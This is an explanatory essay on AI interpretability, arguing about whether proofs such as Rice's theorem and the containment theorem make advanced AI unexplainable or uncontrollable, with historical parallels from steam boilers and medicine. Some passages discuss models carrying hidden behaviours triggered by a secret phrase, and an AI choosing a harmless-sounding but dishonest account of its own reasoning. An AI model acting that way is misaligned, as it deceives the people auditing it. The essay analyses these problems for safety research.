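Interpretability can help an auditor find behaviours that were deliberately added to a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in models with such added behaviours with the same neuron in the original version. The neurons helped an auditor discover what had changed. The paper also found that most of the methods it tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A test that only asked the models questions could have missed this.

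Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. To rule out a hidden behaviour, the auditor must show that it won't occur on any input, but almost everything researchers now measure is an average. The 2.9% rise in loss after Tigges and colleagues removed the weak activations, for example, is an average over a lot of ordinary text. If one of those activations mattered only when the secret phrase appeared, removing it would hardly change the figure.

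Small gaps in understanding also add up. Suppose researchers understand 97% of a model's neurons, and a computation uses 500 neurons chosen at random. On average, about fifteen of them will be ones nobody understands, and the chance that there are none is roughly one in four million. The neurons in a real computation are not a random sample, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how researchers can understand nearly all of a model's neurons and still fully explain very few of its computations.

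Nanda worries that explanations of individual neurons may be incomplete because neurons can act in combination. As Hindustan Times reports it, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is a joke, but correct descriptions of two neurons could indeed fail to reveal what they do together. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which makes about 47 billion pairs, and a behaviour could involve more than two neurons.

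With the addition network, one could settle the matter by running all 12,769 inputs, and would not need an explanation to do it. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so an explanation has to do the work that testing cannot. Let s(x) measure how close the model comes to the forbidden behaviour on input x, and suppose that the behaviour occurs when s(x) reaches a threshold T. An explanation gives an estimate, ŝ(x), which is never off by more than some amount E. The behaviour is ruled out if

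ŝ(x) + E < T for every possible input x

This is difficult for two reasons. E has to be the largest error on any input, including inputs designed to cause trouble, and people cannot find it by testing a sample of ordinary text. The explanation also has to be simple enough for people to check the inequality for all inputs at once, because otherwise they have to test prompts one at a time. A model's written reasoning does not meet this standard, since it is more output from the same system.

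Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has this sort of guarantee in mind when he writes that better interpretability could help to "set bounds on the range of possible errors". According to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, it is hard to certify that a model is safe without explanations for its behaviour. An explanation could rule out a hidden behaviour without covering everything in the model. It could leave out how the model writes sonnets, for example, if someone had shown that nothing in the part that writes them could push s(x) past the threshold.

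## Whether mathematics rules out explaining or controlling advanced AI

A proof would be the strongest support for the permanence premise, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to provide one. In 2019 he argued that superintelligent systems would make some decisions that nobody could explain, even in principle. In 2020 he argued that people cannot fully control advanced AI, and in 2024 he brought these claims together in a book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

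### Compressing a decision

His case against explanation starts with a mortgage lender whose neural network uses a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed every fact and its weight would be accurate, but it would amount to a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. An explanation that named only the two most important facts would be easy to follow but would omit the other ninety-eight, which also contributed. He concludes that an explanation can be accurate or comprehensible, but not both.

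To make this more than a complaint about bad explanations, Yampolskiy compares explaining to lossless compression, which makes a file smaller without losing any of it. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Compression has a well-known limit. There are 2^N strings of N bits, but the number of shorter strings is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

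so no method can give every string a shorter version of its own. In fact, fewer than one string in five hundred can lose ten bits or more.

The counting argument is correct, but it is about strings in general, and a trained network is not a random string. The addition network's table of 12,769 answers would fill many pages, yet it compresses without loss to "add the numbers, and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more". The counting argument doesn't show how many of a language model's decisions compress this well. Some surely don't. If a model has memorised a phone number, there is no short reason why the fourth digit is a 7. Yampolskiy objects that an AI restricted to decisions it can explain would make worse ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that such an AI is impossible.

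Every science leaves out details when it explains things, and this doesn't make those things inexplicable. For example, the gravity of the Moon and the Sun explains the tides, even though this explanation ignores the wind and the shape of each bay.

Yampolskiy does not discuss this objection directly, but his paper contains part of a reply. He writes that there is "a huge difference between understanding something and almost understanding it", and points out that if the lender had considered only the top one or two facts, the decision could have been different. Suppose the network adds up a contribution from each fact and approves anyone whose total is above zero. The two largest contributions are +0.4 and +0.3, and the other ninety-eight are −0.01 each. The total is 0.7 − 0.98 = −0.28, so the network refuses the loan. An explanation based only on the two most important facts would be wrong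 as well as incomplete, because both favoured the applicant.

Some simplifications fail in this way, but others don't. Suppose the two largest contributions had come to +1.5, and the other ninety-eight could never have moved the total by more than 0.98 in either direction. The total would then have been above zero whatever the other ninety-eight contributed. An explanation citing only the two largest would leave out ninety-eight of the hundred facts and still be completely accurate about why the total was above zero. It would have the same form as the guarantee at the end of the previous section, which was an estimate plus a limit on how wrong the estimate can be. "100% accurate" can mean leaving nothing out or getting nothing wrong. Yampolskiy's argument depends on the first meaning, but the second is usually enough for auditors.

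### Explanations as proofs

Yampolskiy makes another argument about systems much smarter than people. He says that an ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program, for example, could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. But the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, then some decisions have no explanation.

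The argument's weak point is the correspondence. Someone who asks why a bank refused a loan wants to know what led to the refusal, not a proof that it was optimal. The output comes from a definite calculation, so there is always a mechanism that explains the decision, whether it was right or wrong. Yampolskiy himself says he does not claim that the correspondence preserves what the decisions are about.

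Yampolskiy later surveyed the field's impossibility results with Mario Brcic of the University of Zagreb. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists two of his claims as not proven: that some decisions are unexplainable and that some explanations are incomprehensible. It notes that the arguments treat an explanation as a proof and do not settle how to measure its accuracy. The paper lists a related theorem by Charlesworth as proven, but that theorem defines comprehending a system as producing correct proofs about it, and it mainly rules out an agent comprehending itself.

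Yampolskiy also appeals to the limits of human intelligence. A parent who tells a five-year-old where babies come from will mention a seed and an egg, not DNA, and Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be larger than the gap between that parent and child. He suggests that people could not grasp any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. If he is right, this would be essential opacity. But this is a conjecture about people, not a theorem, and it assumes that one person must understand the concept unaided. Few people could have invented calculus, yet schools teach it to teenagers, because good notation and small steps reduce the ability required. Nobody knows how far such aids can reduce it.

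A more practical worry is that AI systems could mislead people when they explain themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that anything short of a full record of a computation fits several different computations. A dishonest system can therefore choose whichever explanation sounds harmless, and it will choose better if it has a good model of its audience. This is a good reason not to trust an AI system's own account of why it did something. It is less of a problem for researchers who examine the system's internals, because two explanations that fit the same output often imply different results if a particular neuron is changed, and researchers can test this by changing it.

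### Rice's theorem

Other impossibility claims about AI come from the theory of what computers can and cannot work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. To see why it has no general solution, suppose someone had written such a checker and called it *halts*. They could then write this program:

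contrary(p): if halts(p, p), loop forever; otherwise, stop.

If a checker could always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input, it would be possible to write a program, *contrary*, that takes the code of any program p, runs the checker to find out whether p stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. When *contrary* is given its own code, it runs forever if the checker's answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it runs forever. Either answer is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

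In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from whether programs stop to nearly everything they do. Rice's theorem says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it is longer than a hundred lines, which is easy to decide.

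The proof turns a checker for some behaviour into a checker for halting. Take printing the word "hello" as the behaviour. For any program P and input I, write a new program:

Q: run P on I without showing its output; then print "hello".

Q prints "hello" if and only if P stops on I. So anyone who could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints "hello" could solve the halting problem, which Turing showed is impossible. The same proof works for other behaviours, including dangerous ones.

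Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Anyone can see what this program will do. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that researchers have proved an operating system correct, and that programmers can write code in ways that make it easier to check.

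A checker can even take every program as input, as long as "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Suppose it answers "safe" only when it has found a proof, and "unknown" otherwise. By Rice's theorem, it will always answer "unknown" for some safe programs, but it never has to label a dangerous program "safe". Someone who runs only the programs labelled "safe" will miss out on some useful ones, which may be acceptable. A serious difficulty, unrelated to Rice's theorem, is that they also need a precise definition of "safe", and nobody has one that covers every way of harming people.

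### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same kind of proof to AI. It assumes a definition of harm and considers a function Harm(R, D) that determines whether a program R will harm people when its input is D, the state of the world. It then describes a program that runs an arbitrary computation and does harm if and only if the computation finishes. Harm(R, D) would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

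The proof is sound, but intelligence plays no part in it. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence through a separate assumption that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any other program and take inputs as complex as the world. A laptop can already run any program that fits in its memory, so by this standard it is hardly easier to contain than a superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues more or less accept this. They say that nobody can prove that launching a phone app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway, but they doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, though not because of the theorem. Alfonseca also thinks that nobody could fully control even human-level AI. Yuan (2021) reports that he asked whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. That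 standard is too strict, because parents, employers and police forces have some control over people without controlling them in all circumstances.

The definition of containment is demanding too. According to the paper, a machine is containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Without those last words, never switching a machine on would count as containing it. The checker that may answer "don't know" is less restrictive than that, because it lets through everything it can prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, at best, people would have to live with a small but positive error rate, but with this kind of checker, all the errors could be false alarms.

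*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), a preprint with the same proof, does not include that remark about error rates. The press coverage was less careful than the journal paper. For example, the theorem does not support the Max Planck Society's headline, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*.

CSER's main objection is that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues had already replied to proposals like this. They say that formal verification works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not work under such restrictions. They do not prove this claim about usefulness, and it seems too strong. Most possible programs have nothing to do with anything people care about, so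 a machine could lose the ability to run them and still be very useful. But nobody has built a broadly capable AI system that anyone can verify, so nobody knows how much the restriction would reduce a system's abilities.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most symbols before stopping of any program with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify the busy beavers of every size. When the paper came out, even the five-state case was unsolved, and the best known program wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state program does better, which solved that case even though the general problem is undecidable. The proof came thirty-five years after that program was discovered, and the six-state case looks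 far harder.

### One pass through a finite network

The halting problem arises because some programs can run forever. A language model that computes its next token cannot. It takes a limited number of tokens, passes them through a fixed number of layers and stops. The number of possible inputs is finite, so one could in principle find out whether the model ever gives a certain output by trying them all. No undecidability theorem stands in the way, only the cost. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 tokens is

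50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

A computer that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36 of them.

A proof can cover every input without checking them one at a time. Algebra, for example, shows that the sum of two even numbers is even without testing any pair. In many neural networks, each neuron either passes on its sum (on) or outputs zero (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to a simple linear formula, which a computer can check for all the relevant inputs at once. The computer can therefore go through the patterns instead of the inputs, even when the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. But 300 neurons have about 10^90 patterns, so verification software rules out large groups of patterns together and often uses approximate bounds to save time.

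Some questions about neural networks probably cannot always be answered quickly. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a simple network with one input and one output ever gives an output other than zero. A problem is NP-hard if a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to quickly solve a huge family of other problems, including many scheduling and routing puzzles. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The question about the network is still decidable, which means that an algorithm can always answer it correctly if given enough time.

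Verification software can also test explanations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) gave a proposed circuit and the full network the same input and had the software check whether their outputs could differ by more than a set amount. The check covered every input in a region around chosen images, not just a sample. They report that even tiny changes to an image could break circuits found by sampling, while their own circuits came with a proof for the whole region. Their method gives the kind of error limit an auditor needs, but only for a small part of the possible inputs. The networks they tested were also standard vision models from verification research, which are far smaller than a modern language model.

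### What memory and tools change

Many AI systems are now agents, in which a model runs in a loop, uses tools such as a web browser, and reads the results before its next step. An agent can run for any number of steps. If its only memory is a window of 1,000 tokens and it always responds to the same contents in the same way, it has at most about 10^4,699 different states. It must eventually stop or start repeating itself, so whether it stops is still decidable in principle. If it can also write to storage that grows without limit, it can carry out any computation, and the halting problem applies in full. Real storage is finite, but this makes little practical difference because one gigabyte has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible states.

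The assumptions of Alfonseca and colleagues are plausible for agents. An agent that writes and runs its own code can run almost any program, and an agent that browses the web could come across almost any input. CSER suggests that an AI need not run arbitrary programs, but that restriction would rule out a lot of what people now use agents for.

Some proofs are still possible, because people can prove things about the agent's surroundings. If the operator cuts off every run after an hour, the agent always stops. If the agent can reach a bank's payment system only through a small program that rejects transfers above £100, then proving that this program works proves that the agent cannot make a larger transfer. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack, and no agent restricted in this way can exceed the limit.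 But the small program cannot block harm that looks like permitted behaviour, such as sending £90 to a fraudster.

### Systems without shortcuts

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram described a different obstacle in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). An astronomer can predict an eclipse with formulas instead of simulating every second until it happens. Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what they will do is to run them or do an equivalent amount of work. He calls this computational irreducibility.

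His best-known example is Rule 30, which acts on a row of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. It computes each cell in the next row from the cell above and that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1, while XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. If the first row is a single 1, the next rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111. The middle column soon looks random, and nobody has found a formula that gives its millionth digit quickly. Nobody has proved that no such formula exists, so irreducibility is a conjecture even here, and applying it to language models takes a further step in the argument.

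Rule 30 is still predictable in some ways. The pattern can spread by only one cell per step in each direction, so after a thousand steps every cell more than a thousand places from the centre is still 0. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to the exact output, but some predictions about the range of outputs are still possible. Irreducibility hardly matters for a single pass of a language model, since running a copy takes a moment. It matters more for an agent that works for days, because a copy would need about as much computation as the original and would have to encounter the same events.

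### The smallest circuit

Similar limits apply to interpretability. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how much computation it takes to find circuits in simple feed-forward networks. One problem it considers is finding a small set of neurons, or circuit, that reproduces the network's output on its own. A network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 sets to choose from. The paper proves that this problem is NP-hard even if the circuit has to work for only one given input, and harder still (under standard assumptions) if it has to work for all inputs. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest, in any of the five senses of "approximately" that the paper examines.

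A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how a search can go wrong. A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts, which compute

x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, x₂ XOR x₂

The network combines all six parts with XOR. Anything XOR itself is 0, so the repeated parts cancel out and the output is x₂. The first part alone would be enough. But suppose a search has narrowed the circuit to the first three parts, x₂, x₁ and x₁. Removing any one of them changes the output, so a search that tests one removal at a time stops there, with a circuit three times as large as necessary. Finding the smaller circuit would require testing the removal of pairs, and in a larger network it might require testing groups of any size.

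Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier task. They call a circuit quasi-minimal if it reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential, even if others are superfluous. A search that repeatedly halves the possibilities can find such a circuit in a network of a million parts with roughly twenty tests. Hadad and colleagues' method for finding a circuit from which no single part can be removed could need on the order of a trillion tests. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that existing search programs are good at finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why they often return circuits with unnecessary parts.

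Hardness results like these suggest that no future tool will quickly find the smallest circuit in every network. They do not show that networks cannot be explained, because a circuit with unnecessary parts can still explain an output, though less neatly.

They are also worst-case results, meaning they concern the hardest networks that could exist. Airlines solve NP-hard scheduling problems every day because the cases they face are usually easier than the worst ones. Adolfi and colleagues hope to build on this kind of success, since people could translate several of the one-input problems into a standard logic puzzle for which good solvers exist. They accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but write that the evidence so far is against it. Even so, they say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. The 2026 work on circuits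 made of neurons, which came later, is somewhat more encouraging.

Yampolskiy would answer that in AI safety, as in cryptography, the worst case is what matters. This is right where an intelligent opponent can choose the case, because it will look for one that defeats the checker. But developers can refuse to run a system they have not managed to check, and they can try to design systems that are easier to check. Current training methods do not aim at this, and competition may discourage it, but no theorem rules it out.

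### An order that nobody can obey

Yampolskiy's claim about control concerns what he considers the likely worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Brcic and Yampolskiy say his proof is similar in structure to Gödel's and relies on paradoxes in which an instruction refers to itself. For example, a machine given the order "Disobey this order" would disobey it by obeying and obey it by disobeying, so no machine can carry out every possible order.

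They describe the conditions of the proof as degenerate, and say that it covers only explicit control, in which the machine takes every order literally. They call for more research on implicit, aligned and delegated control. They also note that the proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to an agent's control over itself. A soldier, for example, cannot obey the order "disobey this order" either, but this does not mean that the army is out of control.

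Their table of results is more cautious than the titles of Yampolskiy's papers:

| Claim | Status according to Brcic and Yampolskiy | Conditions they note |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Proven | None in the table |
| Superintelligence cannot be contained | Proven | None in the table; they derive it from Rice's theorem |
| Some AI decisions are unexplainable | Not proven | Treats explanations as proofs; assumes honesty or access to the full model |
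| Some accurate explanations are incomprehensible (Yampolskiy) | Not proven | The same |
| Limits on comprehension (Charlesworth) | Proven | Comprehension means producing proofs |
| AI is uncontrollable | Proven, but not rigorously | Degenerate conditions |
| AI cannot be reliably switched off | Not proven; still open | Holds only under limited assumptions |

Yampolskiy also makes an informal argument, which is more interesting than the paradox. If people stay in control of a superintelligence, some of them will give it contradictory or malicious orders. If the machine overrules them for their own good, people are no longer in control. He concludes that neither arrangement provides both control and safety. This is a real problem about who should have power over such a machine and what should limit it. But people face a version of it with armies and governments, and manage it imperfectly by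 dividing power and restricting what any one person can order.

He also observes that nobody has published a proof that the control problem can be solved. He defines the problem as how people can benefit from an intelligence greater than their own while safely keeping control of it. A proof either way would require mathematical definitions of benefit, control and safety, and no agreed definitions exist.

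## Technologies that were used before they were understood

Nobody has proved that the opacity of AI systems is permanent. The main evidence for permanence is that researchers have spent years trying to explain neural networks and have not finished. The history of technology helps in judging that evidence, because people have often used technologies for decades or centuries before anyone could explain them.

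### Two kinds of ignorance about steam

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built an engine that pumped water out of a coal mine near Dudley. It filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. Newcomen knew what every part of his engine did, but nobody knew how heat produces work, or the most work a ton of coal could do.

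The French engineer Sadi Carnot answered the second question in principle in 1824. He argued that even a perfect engine has a limit, which depends only on the temperatures it works between. In modern notation:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

Both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. If the steam is at 100 °C (373 K) and condenses at 30 °C (303 K), the limit on efficiency is about 19%. Newcomen's engines managed less than 1%. Carnot still thought of heat as a fluid that engines did not use up. Rudolf Clausius corrected this in 1850, 138 years after the Dudley engine, and gave thermodynamics roughly its present form. Until then, not understanding heat mostly meant wasting coal, and engineers reduced the waste without the theory. James Watt patented a separate condenser in 1769 that cut fuel use by more than half.

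Thermodynamics does not explain why boilers burst, and this was the ignorance that killed people. Newcomen's boilers held steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. Thomson (2013), in *Learning from Ignorance*, describes how engineers raised it to about three atmospheres in a locomotive of 1804, and to as much as ten later in the century. A typical boiler on a Mississippi steamboat was a wrought-iron cylinder 42 inches across and a quarter of an inch thick, as Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi report in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994). The average stress in the wall of a cylinder like this is

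σ = pD / 2t

where p is the pressure, D the diameter and t the thickness. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 110 × 42 / 0.5 = 9,240 pounds per square inch. Good wrought iron could bear roughly 50,000, so on paper the boiler was about five times as strong as it needed to be.

Such boilers burst anyway. Stress concentrates around rivet holes, sharp corners and cracks, where it can be several times the average. Corrosion thinned the plates, and when the water ran low, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it. Engineers also ran boilers above their intended pressure when they wanted more power.

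People at the time had other theories, for example that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, the US Congress discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines in 1824 with almost no information about engines or boilers. In 1830 an explosion on the steamboat Helen McGregor killed some 60 people. The government then paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to investigate.

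The Institute's team experimented from 1831 to 1836, and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They showed that the hydrogen theory was wrong, and that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. They also found that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed the water would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. But according to Langlois and colleagues, the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report. Few engineers on the rivers knew of it until 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a printing of 10,000. For more than a decade, researchers understood some things about boilers that most of the people who ran them did not.

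A theory of why metal breaks took much longer. Thomson writes that calculations from the forces between atoms made metals far stronger than they really are, because the strength of a piece of metal depends largely on its defects. In 1921 the British engineer A. A. Griffith worked out when a crack will suddenly spread. Stretched material releases energy as a crack grows, and creating new surfaces uses energy up. The crack runs once the first exceeds the second, at a stress of

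σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

Here E is the stiffness of the material, γ is the energy needed to create a unit area of new surface, and a is half the length of the crack. A crack four times as long therefore halves the stress the material can bear. The formula works best for brittle materials such as glass. In the 1950s, George Irwin extended the theory so that engineers could apply it to metals, using measurements of each metal's toughness.

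### What made boilers safer

Most of the improvement in boiler safety came before engineers used any of this theory. The best early figures are for steamboats on the Mississippi and its tributaries. Multiplying the yearly rates in Langlois and colleagues by their estimates of traffic gives these totals:

| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
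|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 38 | 196 |
| 1847–51 | 68 | 817 | 9 | 105 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

Between the first two periods, explosions became more frequent but travel became safer, because traffic grew even faster. Newspaper readers would have seen only the rising death toll. Craftsmen made most of the early improvements by trial and error. For example, the pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did. Most explosions happened at or near docks. A separate pump, which boatmen called the "doctor", kept the boilers supplied while the boat was stationary, and it came into wide use shortly before 1852.

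Congress passed two safety laws, and only the second seems to have worked. Under the 1838 Act, inspectors' only income from the job was the five dollars that boat owners paid them for each inspection, and the Act gave them no criteria. The 1852 Act set up a federal inspection service and limited a boiler's working pressure to 110 pounds per square inch. Each year inspectors had to fill every boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers, and one safety valve had to be in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. The pressure test works without any theory of fracture. A boiler that fails the test is full of cold water, which barely expands, and nobody gets scalded.

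Langlois and colleagues estimated the effect of the laws with a regression on 36 years of data. After adjusting for the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were, they found that explosions per person-mile fell by about 16% a year, and were a further 65% lower from 1853. The 1838 Act had no detectable effect. The economists suggest that government research may have mattered more than regulation, but they found no statistically significant drop in 1850, just after the Commissioner of Patents spread the Franklin Institute's findings. Research could still have contributed gradually to the trend. It is also uncertain how much of the 65% drop the law caused, because the new pumps and better water gauges spread at about the same time.

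Science did not always help, either. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how working engineers resisted Evans's safety guard, which the Treasury Department introduced under the 1852 Act, and how the device failed.

The inspection system did not prevent the worst accident. In April 1865 the steamboat Sultana stopped at Vicksburg, where workers cut out a bulging section of its boiler and riveted a thinner plate in its place. The boat left with more than 2,000 people aboard, mostly released prisoners of war, although its legal capacity was 376 passengers. The captain, who owned a share in the boat, earned five dollars for each enlisted man and ten for each officer. The boiler exploded, probably killing more than 1,500 people. The patch somewhat supports the warning in American Scientist about repairing a technology that nobody understands. But people could tell the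 boat was overloaded without a theory of fracture, so not every death from a boiler explosion can be blamed on ignorance.

On land, insurers did much of the early inspecting. *Manchester Steam Users Association*, from the Science Museum Group, says that boiler explosions killed 617 people between 1864 and 1874. The association began employing engineers to inspect its members' boilers in 1854. From 1859 British companies combined inspection with insurance, and the Hartford company brought the idea to America in 1866, as *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* recounts. An insurer loses money when a boiler it has passed explodes, so it has more reason to be thorough than an inspector who lives on fees.

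Even so, American boiler explosions became more common for decades. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that the Hartford company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people. By 1897 the company's records showed about one a day. The number of boilers was also growing, so these totals do not show whether individual boilers had become more dangerous. In March 1905 an old backup boiler shot through the roof of the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December, and Thomson notes that investigators blamed a "hidden defect".

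Massachusetts responded with strict boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 and published a general code in 1915, which most states later wrote into law, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. The first edition defined a maximum working pressure and set minimums for the distance between rows of rivets and the capacity of relief valves. Steelmaking improved, and welding replaced rivets. Thomson says the rate of explosions was effectively zero by about 1970, even though power stations were by then using steam at about 160 atmospheres.

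Testing, inspection and better manufacturing therefore accounted for most of the improvement in safety, while theory became important when people wanted more assurance than tests could give. In 1966 a new 164-tonne steam drum at Cockenzie power station in Scotland broke open during its seventh pressure test. It had passed the previous six, some of them at higher pressure. Inspectors had missed a crack 33 centimetres long and 9 centimetres deep. Nobody was seriously hurt because the drum was full of cold water, but it would have gone into service if it had passed that test.

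A nuclear reactor's pressure vessel must not fail even once, and engineers could not show this by counting successful tests. In the 1970s and 1980s British engineers used fracture theory to make a different kind of argument. Let d be the largest crack that an inspection could miss, g the most that such a crack could grow during the vessel's life, and c the smallest crack that would make it burst. The vessel is safe if

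d + g < c

An auditor would need a guarantee of this form to rule out a hidden behaviour in a language model. Thomson writes that the engineering of thick-walled pressure vessels took about two centuries to gain a proper scientific basis.

### Vaccination, anaesthesia and aspirin

In May 1796 Edward Jenner, an English country doctor, scratched fluid from a milkmaid's cowpox sore into the arm of an eight-year-old boy. Some weeks later he deliberately exposed the boy to smallpox, and the boy stayed well. Jenner knew nothing of viruses or antibodies. In 1890, 94 years after Jenner's experiment, Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato showed that the blood of immunised animals contains something that neutralises a germ's poison. In 1957, 161 years after the experiment, Macfarlane Burnet explained how the body comes to make the right antibodies and stays able to make them.

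Doctors judged vaccination by who later caught smallpox. They learned from outbreaks that protection faded, which Jenner had not expected, and began to revaccinate people. They also passed the vaccine from one child's arm to the next without knowing what else was in the fluid, and at Rivalta in Italy in 1861 this gave dozens of children syphilis.

General anaesthesia is still not fully explained. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from his neck, and surgeons soon adopted it widely. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently found that the strength of an anaesthetic depends on how well it dissolves in oil. In modern terms, take the pressure of the gas at which half of patients do not move when the surgeon cuts, and multiply it by the gas's solubility in oil. The answer is about the same for very different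 gases:

nitrous oxide: 1.04 × 1.4 ≈ 1.5

halothane: 0.0075 × 224 ≈ 1.7

The strength of an anaesthetic gas is roughly proportional to its solubility in oil. Halothane, for example, is well over a hundred times as strong as nitrous oxide and well over a hundred times as soluble in oil. This rule predicts the approximate strength of many gases without explaining what they do in the brain. For decades most researchers took it to mean that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act on a protein with no fat present, and researchers have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics affect. Researchers still disagree about how these effects combine to cause unconsciousness.

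People probably died because doctors believed a wrong explanation of how chloroform kills. Chloroform came into use as an anaesthetic in 1847, and in early 1848 Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died under it during an operation on her toenail. In the late 1880s two commissions in Hyderabad concluded that chloroform kills by stopping breathing, and doctors who believed them had less reason to watch the pulse. In 1911 Goodman Levy showed in animals that light chloroform anaesthesia could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart.

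Anaesthesia became much safer without a full theory of how it works. Around 1950, a survey of ten American hospitals found that it contributed to about one death in every 1,560 operations. In rich countries the rate is now far below one in 10,000, thanks to better drugs and training and constant monitoring of oxygen and breathing.

Aspirin took less time to explain. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and in 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Until then, doctors set doses by experience. Not knowing how aspirin worked probably also delayed one of its best uses, against heart attacks. In 1950 the Californian doctor Lawrence Craven reported that patients who took it seemed to avoid them, but large trials began only after researchers had learned that aspirin stops blood platelets clumping. One of these trials, ISIS-2,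 found in 1988 that a month of aspirin cut deaths after a suspected heart attack by about a fifth.

About a decade after Vane discovered how aspirin works, American researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal disease of the brain and liver. They found the link by comparing the medical histories of sick and healthy children. No one had predicted it from the known mechanism.

### A worm with 302 neurons

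The roundworm *C. elegans*, an example from biology rather than technology, shows how far a complete wiring diagram can be from an explanation. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the wiring of its 302 neurons, which they had traced through thousands of electron-microscope images. Forty years later, nobody can fully explain the worm's behaviour from that wiring.

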